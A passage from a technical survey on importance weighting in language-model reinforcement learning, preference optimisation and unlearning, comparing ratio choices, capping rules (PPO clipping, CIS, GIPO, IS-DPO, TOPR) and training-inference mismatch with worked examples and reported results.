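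For example, suppose a response has two tokens, each A or B, and the reward is 1 for BB and 0 otherwise. At each position, the behaviour policy picks B 50% of the time and the current model picks it 80% of the time. The true gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of B at the first position is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, where the last factor is the current model's chance of picking B second. To estimate this from the behaviour policy's data, we multiply the share of responses that are BB (0.25), an importance ratio, and the gradient of the first token's log-probability (0.2). The first token's ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which gives 0.25 × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.08. This would be correct if the behaviour policy wrote the second token. The ratio for the whole response is 1.6² = 2.56, which gives the true gradient, 0.25 × 2.56 × 0.2 = 0.128.

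Token ratios can even move the update in the wrong direction. Suppose responses starting with A now get a reward of 0.6 whatever follows, while those starting with B average 0.8 under the current model and 0.5 under the behaviour policy. The current model should start with B, but an update with token ratios favours A because it uses the behaviour policy's average for B.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes both kinds of ratio as unbiased, but for different objectives. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) attributes the problem with token ratios to giving one reward for the whole response. If two responses share an opening, their token ratios on that opening are identical, even if the current model has become much more likely to continue one way than the other.

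*FlashREINFORCE* also bounds the gap between the two objectives by the largest advantage times the squared length times the average KL divergence per token. With 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL divergence per token is about 0.005, so the bound is 1,250 times the largest advantage. The real bias may be far smaller, but the bound guarantees little unless the KL divergence per token is well below 0.000004.

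Zhang, Ye and colleagues propose a compromise, the prefix ratio, which multiplies the token ratios up to and including the current token. They prove that it removes the bias if the advantage depends only on the text so far. But their method, like GRPO, gives every token the advantage of the complete response, which also depends on later tokens. So in the two-token example, the prefix ratio is exact for the second token but still gives 0.08 for the first. When the reward is for the whole response, only the response ratio removes all the bias. The table shows the effect on 1,000 responses of 500 tokens under the lognormal model.

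| Ratio | Text still distributed as the behaviour policy wrote it | 1,000 responses count as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Everything before and after the token | 990 |
| Prefix, at token 100 | Everything after the token | 368 |
| Whole response | None | 7 |

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) calls the exact response-level gradient usually intractable because of its numerical range and variance. Developers have not settled on one alternative. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip token ratios, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld clip a length-normalized response ratio.

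### Mismatch between generating and training software

In reinforcement learning, some of the gap between μ and π comes from the software. To measure it, researchers record the probability that the generating software gave each token when it drew it. They then run the training software on the same text with the same parameters and compare the log-probabilities. If the current model has changed since it generated the text, Li, Zhou and Lan also evaluate the older parameters, π_old, in the training software, which splits the log-ratio exactly into two parts:

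log π(y) − log μ(y) = [log π(y) − log π_old(y)] + [log π_old(y) − log μ(y)]

The first bracket is the policy lag, which comes from updates to the model. The second is the numerical discrepancy between the two pieces of software. When Li, Zhou and Lan generated text with 8-bit numbers, the discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training. With 16-bit numbers it was below 0.001, but the policy lag of a copy they never refreshed grew about a hundredfold within 40 steps.

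Yu and colleagues compared the two programs on a mixture-of-experts model and on a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. At 6,000 positions, they examined the log-probabilities of up to 256 of the most likely next tokens. The two programs' log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 in 9.87% of cases for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.003% for the dense one. On average, the programs sent a token to different experts in 3.7 of the 24 layers. These routing differences do not explain the whole gap between the models, because even at positions where all 24 layers agreed, the mixture-of-experts discrepancies were about three times as widely spread as the dense ones. Routing differences at earlier tokens may have contributed.

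The mismatch also tends to be larger for tokens the model gives a lower probability. Among the tokens that the mixture-of-experts model generated, the typical log-ratio was about 0.12 for those with probability below 50% and 0.00001 for those above 99.9%. A response with many low-probability tokens can therefore have a much more variable ratio than a predictable response of the same length. The 500-token example does not include this effect.

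*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) attributes the numerical discrepancy to differences in how the generating and training software implement the same operations and in the order in which they add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result, and the number of responses processed together can change it too. Li, Zhou and Lan list further sources of mismatch that better record-keeping can remove. For example, the generating software may sample only from the most likely tokens but report probabilities calculated before that restriction, or the training software may split the text into different tokens.

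*Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests whether numerical discrepancies matter by training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with standard generating software and with software built to match the training software's probabilities exactly. Both runs made one update per batch. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with the standard software, but kept improving and reached 0.753 with the matching software. The mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, so this is stronger evidence of harm than a correlation between mismatch and collapse. Truncating ratios or lowering the learning rate can limit the damage, but neither makes the probabilities agree.

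The team also compared two denominators for the ratio when training a smaller model with GRPO. Some systems use the probabilities recorded by the generating software, while others recompute them with the training software. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, but the KL estimates stayed close to those of the run without mismatch. With the recorded probabilities, which are the correct denominator, the reward still fell to about 0.4, but the KL estimates rose noticeably, so the problem was visible.

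### Preference data and forget sets

For preference data and forget sets, the correct denominator for the importance weight is often unavailable. A team can recompute it only if a known model wrote the text and the team has that model's parameters, prompt format and sampling settings. All the mismatch experiments above concern reinforcement learning, so the limits described here follow from the definitions rather than from tests on these datasets.

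The current model's average log-probability on the text is always measurable. Its negative equals KL(μ‖π) plus the entropy of the source, which measures how varied the source's text is. The entropy is unknown, but it stays the same during training and cancels when comparing two models on the same text. If the average log-probability of a response is −120 under the reference model and −110 under the current one, KL(μ‖π) has fallen by 10, but without the entropy we can't tell whether it fell from 70 to 60 or from 15 to 5. Entropy cannot be negative, so the current KL(μ‖π) is at most 110.

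This divergence, KL(μ‖π), is the reverse of the one in the sample-size theorem, KL(π‖μ), and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the current model generates only half of the responses that the source generates, in the same proportions. The ratio is 2 for those responses and 0 for the rest, so the ESS is half the sample and importance sampling works well. Yet KL(μ‖π) is infinite, because the current model gives some of the source's text zero probability. Computing KL(π‖μ) would require the source's probabilities for responses that the current model generates.

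Using the reference model in place of the source leaves out one factor of the importance ratio:

π(y)/μ(y) = [π(y)/π_ref(y)] × [π_ref(y)/μ(y)]

The ratio of the current model to the reference model leaves out the second factor, the gap that existed before training, so the ESS starts at 100% however poorly the reference model fits the text. Later in training, the average ratio over the data need not be 1, because the reference model did not produce the samples. The mean ratio can therefore no longer be used to detect missing responses, and the second moment no longer gives the chi-squared divergence between the current model and the source. The ESS also does not depend on any factor common to all the ratios, so it is still 100% if unlearning makes every forget response e⁵⁰ times less likely.

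The ESS formula can still measure how evenly a loss spreads its update if it uses the sizes of the gradient weights instead of the ratios. In the earlier NPO batch, where one of 32 forget responses had about 70% of the total weight, the effective sample size is about 2. This calculation doesn't require knowing who wrote the text.

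## Limiting the largest weights

A few large ratios cause most of the variance, so most remedies begin by limiting them. Truncation, PPO clipping and masking can all do this, but each treats a sample with a large ratio differently.

### Three rules and their gradients

Under truncation, a sample whose ratio r exceeds the cap c still contributes, with weight c.

PPO takes the smaller of two quantities (Liu, 2026, *The Clipping Function in PPO*). The first is the ratio r times the advantage A, and the second is the same product with r limited to a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, the result is A × min(r, 1.2) when the advantage is positive and A × max(r, 0.8) when it is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. The gradient is zero wherever 1.2 or 0.8 replaces r.

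Masking drops every sample whose ratio lies outside a set range, regardless of the sample's advantage. The table lists the resulting gradient weights as multiples of the size of the advantage.

| Rule | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50 |
| Truncation at 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| PPO clipping, positive advantage | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
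| PPO clipping, negative advantage | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 50 |
| Masking outside 0.5 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

PPO clipping suits fresh batches, where every token's ratio starts at 1 and exceeds the clipping limit of 1.2 only after updates have made the token more likely. In old data, a token can have a ratio of 50 before the first update. If its advantage is positive, PPO discards the token before the model has learned anything from it.

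CISPO, a policy-gradient loss for language models, limits the ratio without dropping the token. Thinking Machines' published code restricts the ratio to a range, treats the result as a constant, and multiplies it by the advantage and the log-probability. In NVIDIA's example settings the range is 0 to 6, so only the upper limit matters and the loss truncates the ratio at 6. A lower limit above 0 would also raise small weights, which has different effects.

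The training library XTuner offers truncation and masking as separate modes. In both modes, it first clamps the log-ratio to between −20 and 20. This still allows ratios up to about 485 million, so it prevents numerical overflow but does little to reduce variance.

### The bias and variance of a capped estimate

A cap removes the part of each ratio above c. When estimating an expected reward, the bias is therefore

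bias = −average over μ of max(r − c, 0) × R(y)

The variance per sample is at most c if no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, because min(r, c)² is never more than c × r, and r averages 1 under the behaviour policy. Yu and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for gradients.

Suppose the behaviour policy generates a response 1% of the time and the current model would generate it 50% of the time, so its importance ratio is 50. The response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, so the true expected reward is 0.5. In a batch of 100 samples, the response is missing 37% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. If it appears once, the estimate is exactly 0.5, if it appears twice, the estimate is 1, and so on. The mean squared error is about 0.25, hardly better than always guessing 0.

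With a cap of 5, each copy adds a tenth as much. The average estimate falls to 0.05, a bias of −0.45, but the variance per sample falls from 24.75 to about 0.25. The table shows the squared error and the cap that would minimize it for three batch sizes.

| Samples | Exact ratio | Cap of 5 | Best cap | Error with best cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.475 | 0.227 | 4.6 | 0.227 |
| 100 | 0.248 | 0.205 | 25 | 0.124 |
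| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.203 | 45 | 0.023 |

The cap of 5 gives a smaller error than the exact ratio up to 121 samples and a larger one beyond that. With 1,000 samples, its error is eight times that of the exact ratio, and nearly all of it is bias. The best cap here is 50/(1 + 99/n) for n samples, so it rises towards the full ratio as data accumulate. Training teams don't know the probabilities and reward needed to calculate it in advance, so they choose caps by trial.

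Bias in a gradient matters less if it only makes the update smaller, since a higher learning rate can compensate. But a cap shrinks the weights of some responses and not others, so it can also change the update's direction. If the only alternative to the rare response earns 0.2 instead of 0, the true gradient with respect to the rare response's log-odds is 0.2, and training should make that response more likely. With the cap of 5, the gradient is −0.025, so training makes the rare response less likely even though its reward is five times as high. Subtracting the average reward first, as GRPO does, restores the correct direction in this case, though the gradient is still too small.

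A cap can also greatly raise the effective sample size. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses with 500 tokens each, the lognormal model gave an effective sample size of about 7. A cap of 12 would affect only 1.3% of the responses, but would cut the second moment of the weights from 148 to 3.7 and raise the effective sample size to about 115. It would also remove 35% of the total weight, all of it from the responses whose probability under the current model is highest relative to their probability under the behaviour policy.

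### Retrace and V-trace

Truncated importance sampling has appeared in the statistical literature since at least 2008, and reinforcement learning researchers adopted it for a related problem. Many algorithms estimate how good a situation is from the rewards that followed it. If an older policy chose the later actions, the estimate needs an importance ratio for each of those actions, and the product of these ratios can become very large.

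*GIPO* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes two solutions. Retrace (2016) caps the ratio at each step before multiplying the ratios together, and adds a factor λ that reduces the influence of distant steps. If the cap is 1 and λ is 0.95, a reward 50 steps later gets a weight of at most 0.08. V-trace (2018) is part of IMPALA, a system in which many machines collect experience for one learner, whose policy is always somewhat more recent than theirs. V-trace uses one cap for the policy gradient and another for passing later rewards back to earlier steps, so a designer can set the two separately.

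Lu and colleagues point out that these methods mainly improve the advantage estimate. A policy loss with PPO clipping can still discard a sample, however good its advantage estimate is. GRPO has no value function to correct, so for language models the main question is how to limit the weight in the policy gradient.

### A cap that depends on the token's probability

Yu and colleagues designed calibrated importance sampling (CIS) for the mismatch between generating and training software. Their ratio k is the training software's probability p for a token divided by the generating software's probability for it, with identical parameters. They separate this ratio into the token's probability and the actual disagreement between the programs:

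k = p + (1 − p) e^ε

Here ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. Suppose the training software gives a token four times the odds that the generating software did, so e^ε is 4. If p is 0.5, the ratio is 2.5. If p is 0.99, the ratio is only 1.03. A fixed cap of 2 would truncate the first ratio but not the second, even though the log-odds differ by the same amount in both cases.

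CIS instead caps e^ε at 1 + λ, which is the same as capping the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p). With the default λ of 2.3, the ratio is capped at 2.15 for a token with p = 0.5 and at 1.023 for one with p = 0.99, so both tokens in the example exceed their caps. Measurements support treating the two tokens alike, since the spread of ε changed by less than a factor of two as 1 − p varied across six orders of magnitude.

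The team trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on five mathematical benchmarks. The figures are average accuracies in percent over three runs.

| Treatment of the ratio | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
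| Fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masking outside a range | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS has the highest average on every model, but its lead over masking is similar in size to the variation between runs. Changing which tokens were truncated made a much larger difference. On the smallest model, Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13, so that it truncated about as many tokens as CIS (4.3% against 3.8%). Average accuracy dropped to 8.9%, far below the untrained model, though the runs varied widely. Two rules that truncate equally often can therefore introduce very different biases, because a low fixed cap mainly truncates improbable tokens, where moderate disagreements produce large ratios.

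CIS sets no lower limit on token weights. Tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of the ratios, so raising the small ratios could hardly reduce it. When the team tested a lower limit of (1 + p)/2, accuracy fell to 6.0%, the worst result of all their variants.

### A weight that fades in both directions

GIPO multiplies the importance ratio by a bell-shaped factor:

weight = r × exp( −(log r)² / (2σ²) )

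The factor is 1 when r is 1 and falls by the same amount for a ratio and its reciprocal. The full weight peaks at e^(σ²/2), when r = e^(σ²). With σ = 1, the maximum is 1.65 at a ratio of 2.7. As σ grows, the rule approaches ordinary importance sampling.

Lu and colleagues introduced GIPO because PPO clipping discards so much old data. They tested it on ten simulated robot-manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with five runs each, using stored experience that was often outdated. Averaged over the middle half of the normalized results, GIPO with σ = 1 scored 0.73, PPO 0.18, and SAPO, an earlier method with smooth weights, 0.41. Every other GIPO setting they tried also beat both. GIPO also learned faster than either when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on LIBERO, a second robotics benchmark, but those curves come from single runs. With fresher Meta-World data, the methods'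 scores were closer and their ranking depended on the task.

In a small grid world where the gradient's bias and variance could be calculated exactly, PPO's clip removed every sample when the data was old or moderately old. Its gradient therefore had zero variance, which would have made PPO the best method if judged by variance alone.

GIPO keeps some gradient from every sample, but often very little. At σ = 1, a response with a ratio of 50 gets a weight of 0.024, compared with 5 under a cap of 5. In the earlier example with a reward of 1, GIPO's estimate would therefore be no better than a guess of 0. GIPO also shrinks small ratios, so a ratio of 0.1 becomes a weight of 0.007. This adds bias and barely reduces variance, although it may help by weakening the push on negative examples that are already unlikely. The robotics experiments compare GIPO with PPO and SAPO but not with a simple cap,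 so they support keeping old samples more strongly than they support the bell shape.

### Importance weights for preference pairs

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) uses truncated ratios in preference losses. Direct alignment algorithms, which include DPO and similar methods, train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They can over-optimize, meaning that the model keeps moving away from the reference model while its answers get worse.

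Their explanation starts from the difference between a pair's two log-ratios, ρ = log r⁺ − log r⁻, where both ratios compare the current model with the reference model. The loss is a function f of βρ. Near the start of training, where ρ is close to 0, a Taylor expansion splits it into three parts:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½ f″(0)β²ρ²

The linear term separates the preferred response from the rejected one, and the squared term penalizes movement. If the current model writes the pairs, the average gradient of ½ρ² is proportional to the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), so the penalty keeps the model close to the reference. With pairs from the reference model, this no longer holds. The gradient becomes

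2 × average of (log r) ∇ log π(y) + 2 KL(π_ref‖π) × average of ∇ log π(y)

where both averages are over the reference model's responses. Nguyen and colleagues observe that minimizing the second part pushes down preferred and rejected responses alike. But the first part works against it. Added together, the two parts multiply each response's gradient by its log-ratio minus the average log-ratio, and these coefficients average to zero. If every response in the data has become e⁵ times less likely, the total is exactly zero. The penalty doesn't directly lower all the responses, then, but it also does nothing to bring them back.

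Their remedy, IS-DAA (IS-DPO when applied to DPO), multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio for the whole pair:

w = r⁺ × r⁻

The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss on fresh pairs, and the squared term again gives the gradient of the KL divergence. This requires that the reference model generated the data and gives nonzero probability to everything the current model might generate.

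The argument was tested on a problem with four actions. The reference model chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. A smaller β allows the best policy to move further from the reference. This policy chooses the second action 18% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.05. The test compared the direction of the squared penalty's gradient with that of the true KL gradient while the policy was being learned. For large β, the two directions agreed closely with or without importance weights. For small β, the unweighted gradient moved away from the KL gradient's direction and could even point the opposite way, while the weighted gradient stayed close throughout. With so few actions, this tests the bias correction more than the variance.

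Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model to summarize Reddit posts. A separate reward model supplied both the preference labels and the final judgements. With β at 0.01, DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off. IS-DPO also stayed much closer to the reference model. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's preferred responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. The advantage over DPO was smaller on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instruction-following, where IS-DPO scored 6.3%, DPO 5.8% and a competing method called χPO 6.9%.

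### A cap or a floor

The paper describes its limit on the weight inconsistently. The abstract describes a maximum, and Nguyen and colleagues kept that wording in the version published at NeurIPS, but the equation, max(w, ε), sets a minimum. A minimum would not prevent the extreme weights the equation is meant to control. It would also let pairs whose ratios had collapsed keep influencing training, and the paper attributes much of its success to that influence fading.

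The results for different values of ε also make more sense if ε is the maximum weight allowed. The win rate was highest, about 92%, at log ε = 1, and the paper explains that larger values risk letting a few heavily weighted samples dominate. The equation is probably a misprint for min(w, ε), which would make the best cap about 2.7.

### Which tail produces the gains

Even if the rule is a cap, it may help for another reason. The average ratio fell during training, and Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to stopping training early, because fewer pairs contribute to the update as more responses become unlikely.

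Suppose training has made the preferred response e⁵ times less likely and the rejected one e¹⁵ times less likely. With β = 0.01, DPO's sigmoid factor has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.48, so DPO still weights this pair almost as heavily as on the first step. With β = 0.1, the factor would have fallen to 0.27. IS-DPO multiplies this factor by e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths. Because DPO's factor falls less when β is small, this would explain why the importance weight helps most then.

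The cap takes effect only when the preferred response has gained more log-probability than the rejected one has lost, by at least 1 if the cap is 2.7. Some pairs probably meet this condition, since changing the cap changed the results. But the experiment varied only the cap, not the lower tail. Capping w at 1 would show how much of the benefit comes from fading alone, and setting a floor of 1 would show how much remains without fading.

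The model's divergence from the reference also gives reason to doubt that IS-DPO succeeds by accurately estimating the loss on fresh pairs. With β at 0.01, training settled where the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) was about 5.5, so the divergence was about 30. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, importance sampling at that divergence needs roughly e³⁰ samples, or ten trillion. The falling average adds to the doubt, because ratios average 1 when the reference model wrote the data and the sample covers what the current model would write. By that stage, the weight restrains training more than it corrects the loss, and it no longer estimates what the current model would produce.

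### Other truncated weights

*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar weight without preference pairs. The method trains a language model and a value function, with two squared-error losses, to give consistent estimates of the future reward each token leads to. It multiplies both losses by min(r, e), where r is the ratio for the whole response and e is about 2.7, and excludes the weight from the gradient. The initial model generated the responses, 20 for each problem, so the denominator of r is nearly correct, though not exact because the sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens.

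With both weights, a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters solved 64.5% of GSM8K problems. Without the weight on the language model's loss, it solved at most 58.7%. This shows that the weight helped, but not whether the cap mattered, because the comparison doesn't include an untruncated ratio. For DPO, *TIS-DPO* (Liu, 2025) instead estimates a weight for each token by contrasting two language models.

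For image and video generators, *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces instability to low importance ratios. These diffusion models start from noise and remove it over as many as 1,000 timesteps. Diffusion-DPO, the standard preference loss for them, compares the preferred and rejected images at a random timestep. Yang and colleagues found importance ratios below 0.9 only in the first 63 or so timesteps. When they trained on all timesteps, the rewards of preferred and rejected images both fell. Leaving out roughly the first 60 widened the gap between the two rewards, but both still fell. When they used the ratio as a weight and dropped timesteps whenever it was below 0.9, the preferred images' rewards rose.

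They describe very small weights as a source of variance, but a sample with a small weight contributes little to a weighted sum. Diffusion-DPO doesn't apply these weights, so the troublesome timesteps enter its loss at full weight. A low ratio identifies these timesteps, and the weight or mask then removes them.

The SIPO results suggest that removing unreliable timesteps matters more than the exact form of the correction. On a video model with 2 billion parameters, Diffusion-DPO's quality score fell from 80.9 before training to 67.3 after 1,000 steps. A version that clips the ratio and masks unreliable timesteps reached 81.5, and the full SIPO method reached 81.7. These two scores are close even though SIPO uses the reciprocal of the ratio, restricted to a range around 1, so its weights move in the opposite direction from the simpler version's. In another test, the researchers trained an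 older image model on 700,000 pictures from much stronger generators. Diffusion-DPO made the model worse, while importance weighting preserved its original performance without clearly improving it.

### Why a cap does little for gradient ascent

Gradient ascent gives every response in the forget set a weight of 1, so it has no large weights to limit. Weighting each response by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference model would not create any either, because all the ratios start at 1 and unlearning aims to lower them. A response that has become e¹⁰ times less likely gets a weight of about 0.00005, with or without a cap of 5.

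The ratio of the model's probability for a text to the true source's probability could start far above 1, and a cap would then take effect. For example, a model that has memorized a passage may give it a probability of 0.5, although its author would almost never have produced exactly those words again. But this ratio is usually unknown, and an unbiased estimate of gradient ascent's own objective doesn't require it.

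Caps have more effect in unlearning methods based on reinforcement learning. ReRULE, for example, reuses responses from earlier in training. If a stored response is a refusal that training has since encouraged, its ratio can rise well above 1, and the cap keeps it from dominating the batch.

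## Reducing the push on text the model already finds unlikely

Gradient ascent does harm because it keeps a weight of 1 on text whose ratio has fallen close to 0, long after the model has stopped generating that text. Several methods therefore reduce the weight on a negative example as it becomes less likely.

### Negative examples in fresh and fixed data

In the earlier two-response example, the push against a negative response in fixed data never faded, however rare the response became, unless the importance ratio weakened it. On-policy training doesn't need this weight, because the model samples a response less often as it becomes less likely. If the probability of a wrong answer falls from 1% to one in a million, the model writes it ten thousand times less often, while a fixed dataset still contains it at the original rate.

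Le Roux and colleagues point out that unweighted REINFORCE on fixed data keeps driving the logits of negative examples down without limit. Because all responses share the model's parameters, these extreme logits eventually ruin its other output too. Positive examples don't have this problem, because the push on a correct answer fades as its probability approaches 1.

Reinforcement learning methods often subtract a constant c, called a baseline, from every reward. On-policy, this leaves the average gradient unchanged. On fixed data, Le Roux and colleagues prove that it adds c × KL(μ‖π) to the objective, so a negative baseline pulls the model π back towards the behaviour policy μ. But the baseline guarantees stability only if it is as low as the lowest reward. With rewards of 1 and −1, this requires c = −1, which raises the reward for correct responses to 2 and the reward for wrong ones to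 0, so training is stable because it no longer uses the negative examples.

### TOPR's four limits

Le Roux and colleagues designed Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) to keep the negative examples. TOPR weights each response by its importance ratio, restricted to a range. Responses with positive and negative rewards have separate ranges, and other choices of these four limits give several familiar methods.

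| Method | Range for positive examples | Range for negative examples | Bounded objective | Learns positive examples quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Unweighted REINFORCE | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | No | Yes |
| Exact importance ratio | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | Yes | No |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | No |
| TOPR | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |

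TOPR thus gives every correct response a weight of 1 and every wrong response the smaller of its ratio and 1. If a correct response and a wrong response are both a hundred times less likely under the current model than under the behaviour policy, truncated importance sampling gives each a weight of 0.01. TOPR gives the wrong one 0.01 but the correct one 1, so training can make the correct response likely again.

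The fixed weight on correct responses makes TOPR a biased estimate of the policy gradient. Le Roux and colleagues accept this bias because the true policy gradient is slow to reinforce correct responses that the model seldom writes.

### Why the lower limit has to be zero

To find out what TOPR optimizes, Le Roux and colleagues worked backwards from the weights to an objective. It is the average over the data of R(y) × ρ(r), where the taper function ρ depends on the ratio r and the limits a and b:

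ρ(r) = a(1 + log(r/a)) if r is below a

ρ(r) = r if r is between a and b

ρ(r) = b(1 + log(r/b)) if r is above b

The derivative of the taper function ρ with respect to log r is a, r or b in the three cases, which is the ratio r clipped to the range [a, b]. Since ρ never exceeds r, the objective is a lower bound on the true expected reward when all rewards are positive. For a negative reward the inequality reverses, so training can raise the objective without improving the true expected reward.

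How far the objective can rise depends on the lower limit. If the limit is 0.1 and a wrong response with a reward of −1 becomes e⁵⁰ times less likely, ρ is about −4.7, so the response contributes +4.7 times its share of the data to the objective. At e¹⁰⁰ the multiple is +9.7, and every further factor of e¹⁰ adds 1. With a lower limit of 0, ρ equals r near zero, so the contribution can approach 0 from below but never pass it. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is always bounded if the lower limit for negative examples is 0, and unbounded for any lower limit above 0 if any reward is negative.

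A floor under the weights is therefore misleading, because it controls variance by the usual measures. Suppose a batch has 100 wrong responses, of which 10 have a ratio of 1 and 90 have a ratio of 0.001. The effective sample size of these weights is about 10. A floor of 0.5 raises it to 93 and cuts the variance of the weights from 0.09 to 0.02. However, the 90 responses that the model almost never writes now receive 82% of the total weight, up from 0.9%. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread, and for negative examples an even spread puts the strongest push on the responses that least need correcting.

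A floor under the weights of positive examples doesn't cause this harm, because a log-probability cannot exceed 0. TOPR sets this floor to 1.

### Tests on mathematics problems

Le Roux and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The model first wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems and 32 to each of 7,500 MATH problems. The researchers then trained it in a single pass over these solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and no penalty for moving away from the initial model. The data became more off-policy during the pass.

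On GSM8K, unweighted REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions no longer stated a final answer in the required form. PPO soon stopped improving because most of the data had moved outside its clipping range. DPO did better but finished well below TOPR. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model than TOPR did, so the wrong solutions held useful information. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the initial model's accuracy.

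Unweighted REINFORCE and TOPR differ in only one of the four limits, the lower limit for negative examples, which is 1 in unweighted REINFORCE and 0 in TOPR. The collapse is therefore good evidence that this limit matters, but the comparison doesn't test small nonzero limits, which only the proof supports.

Le Roux and colleagues built two datasets of 50,000 GSM8K solutions each, one with 10% correct and the other with 50%. They varied the baseline c, which multiplies the weight of correct solutions by 1 − c and of wrong ones by 1 + c. When half the solutions are correct, a baseline of 0.8 multiplies the weight of correct solutions by 0.2 and of wrong ones by 1.8, so the correct solutions have only 10% of the total weight. In both datasets, accuracy was highest when correct solutions had about 10–20% of the weight, and it dropped markedly when they had more than 50%.

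When the share of correct solutions was low, TOPR was more reliable than truncated importance sampling. When wrong solutions dominate, training tends to make correct solutions less likely too, and truncated importance sampling then gives them weights too small to make them likely again. When the share was high, the two methods performed about equally, and truncated importance sampling reached a slightly higher best score. The floor for positive examples therefore seems to improve robustness more than peak accuracy.

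Another experiment removed the upper limits. With the default settings, the exact ratio performed as well as TOPR, but its gradients grew steadily larger as the data became more off-policy. Gradient clipping hid the problem by scaling down the whole update whenever its length exceeded a threshold, here 1. (This is unrelated to PPO's clipping of ratios.) It also helped that only about a third of the solutions were wrong. Le Roux and colleagues then raised the threshold to 100 and the share of wrong solutions to 60%. With the exact ratio, 31% of the model's reasoning was bad by the end, compared with 12% before training. TOPR also did worse under these settings but still improved on the initial model.

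This run is evidence for an upper limit on the weights. It doesn't test the lower limit for negative examples, because the exact ratio and TOPR both let those weights fall to 0. It also changed how positive examples were treated, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from large weights on wrong solutions.

In a longer experiment, Le Roux and colleagues repeatedly generated new solutions and trained on them. On GSM8K, they kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. This reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for solutions drawn at random. The same selection helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

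In all these experiments, the model at the start of the round generated the data. Le Roux and colleagues expect numerical difficulties with text from other sources. The ratios for such text can start near 0, or they can be unknown, as with many forget sets and preference datasets. Substituting the reference model's probability for the source's unknown probability gives a forget response a weight of min(r, 1), which behaves much like NPO's weight with β = 1.

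### How fast the probability falls

Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly gradient ascent and NPO change a model, which a bound on the objective does not determine. They studied logistic regression, a simple model that predicts one of two labels from a weighted sum of the inputs. They proved that the distance the model moves after t steps is proportional to t under gradient ascent but grows only as the logarithm of t under NPO.

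The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Let b be the amount by which unlearning has lowered the log-probability of a forget response, so that r = e⁻ᵇ, and suppose a step with a weight of 1 lowers it by c. Under gradient ascent the weight stays at 1, so b = ct. If the weight is instead r^β, which is NPO's weight for small r apart from a constant, each step lowers the log-probability by c e^(−βb). Treating the steps as continuous, this gives

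b = (1/β) log(1 + βct)

The table shows the fall in log-probability when c = 1. The column for weight r corresponds to TOPR's rule for negative examples, and the last column adds a floor of 0.01 to it.

| Steps | Weight 1 | Weight r^0.1 | Weight r | Weight r, never below 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 24 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 46 | 6.9 | 14 |
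| 10,000 | 10,000 | 69 | 9.2 | 104 |

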